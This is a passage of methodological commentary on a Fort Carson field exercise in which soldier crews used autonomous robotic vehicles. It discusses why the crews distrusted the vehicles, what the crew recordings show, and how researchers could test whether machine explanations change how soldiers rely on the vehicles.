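The soldiers also did many tasks by hand, often avoiding the robots' autonomous functions, and were slow to adopt the new technology. Their good scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the crews worked with those functions.

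Brewer and colleagues give several possible reasons for the low trust. The systems were new and still in development, the displays had technical faults, and safety limits kept the vehicles slow in autonomous mode. The researchers also suggest that when the systems failed, they may not have shown clearly enough what was wrong. An explanation might have helped with this, but it would not have made the vehicles faster or repaired the displays.

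The soldiers may also have been right to distrust the vehicles. Brewer and colleagues do not report how often the autonomous functions worked correctly, so we can't tell whether driving by hand was disuse or good judgement. If the functions were unreliable, an explanation that persuaded soldiers to use them more would have been harmful.

The gunners in the exercise rated the autonomous driving poorly even though they did not use it themselves, a result that experiments with one person and one robot cannot produce. Brewer and colleagues suggest they may have picked up this opinion from the operators. If so, a robot that explains a failure only to its operator may still affect the whole crew's trust, depending on what the operator tells the others.

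The recordings add a measure that does not depend on questionnaires. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", usually made up 6% to 8% of what crews said, but only about 4% in the lowest-scoring of the four runs that the researchers transcribed. Using such words more often could be a sign of good teamwork, but a crew that cannot find its targets also has less to report seeing, so trouble finding targets may explain both the low score and the lower percentage.

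### What it would take to test an explanation in the field

Field observation can show whether people switch a function off, work around it or change these habits over months of use. In the Fort Carson exercise, soldiers were seen working by hand, which a laboratory task might not have allowed. But the exercise didn't compare crews with and without explanations, so it can't show whether hand-written explanations would have changed what the soldiers did.

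Adding explanations halfway through such an exercise would not settle the question, because trust can change with experience alone. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* mentions research in which people grew more comfortable relying on an autonomous drone over time. Researchers who compared a team before and after the change could mistake the effects of that familiarity, or of a software repair made in the same week, for effects of the explanations.

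Random assignment would help, but four crews are too few. There are only six ways to choose which two receive explanations, so even if the explanations did nothing, there would be a one in six chance that the two best crews received them. Having each crew work some days with explanations and some without, in random order, would yield more comparisons from the same soldiers. But crews would remember a prepared warning on the days without it, so this design suits messages about individual decisions better than advice given once in advance.

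Researchers would also need to record whether the robot was right each time a soldier followed or overrode it. They could not tell from gunnery scores and trust ratings alone whether a crew had learned when to take over or had only become more willing to let the robot drive.
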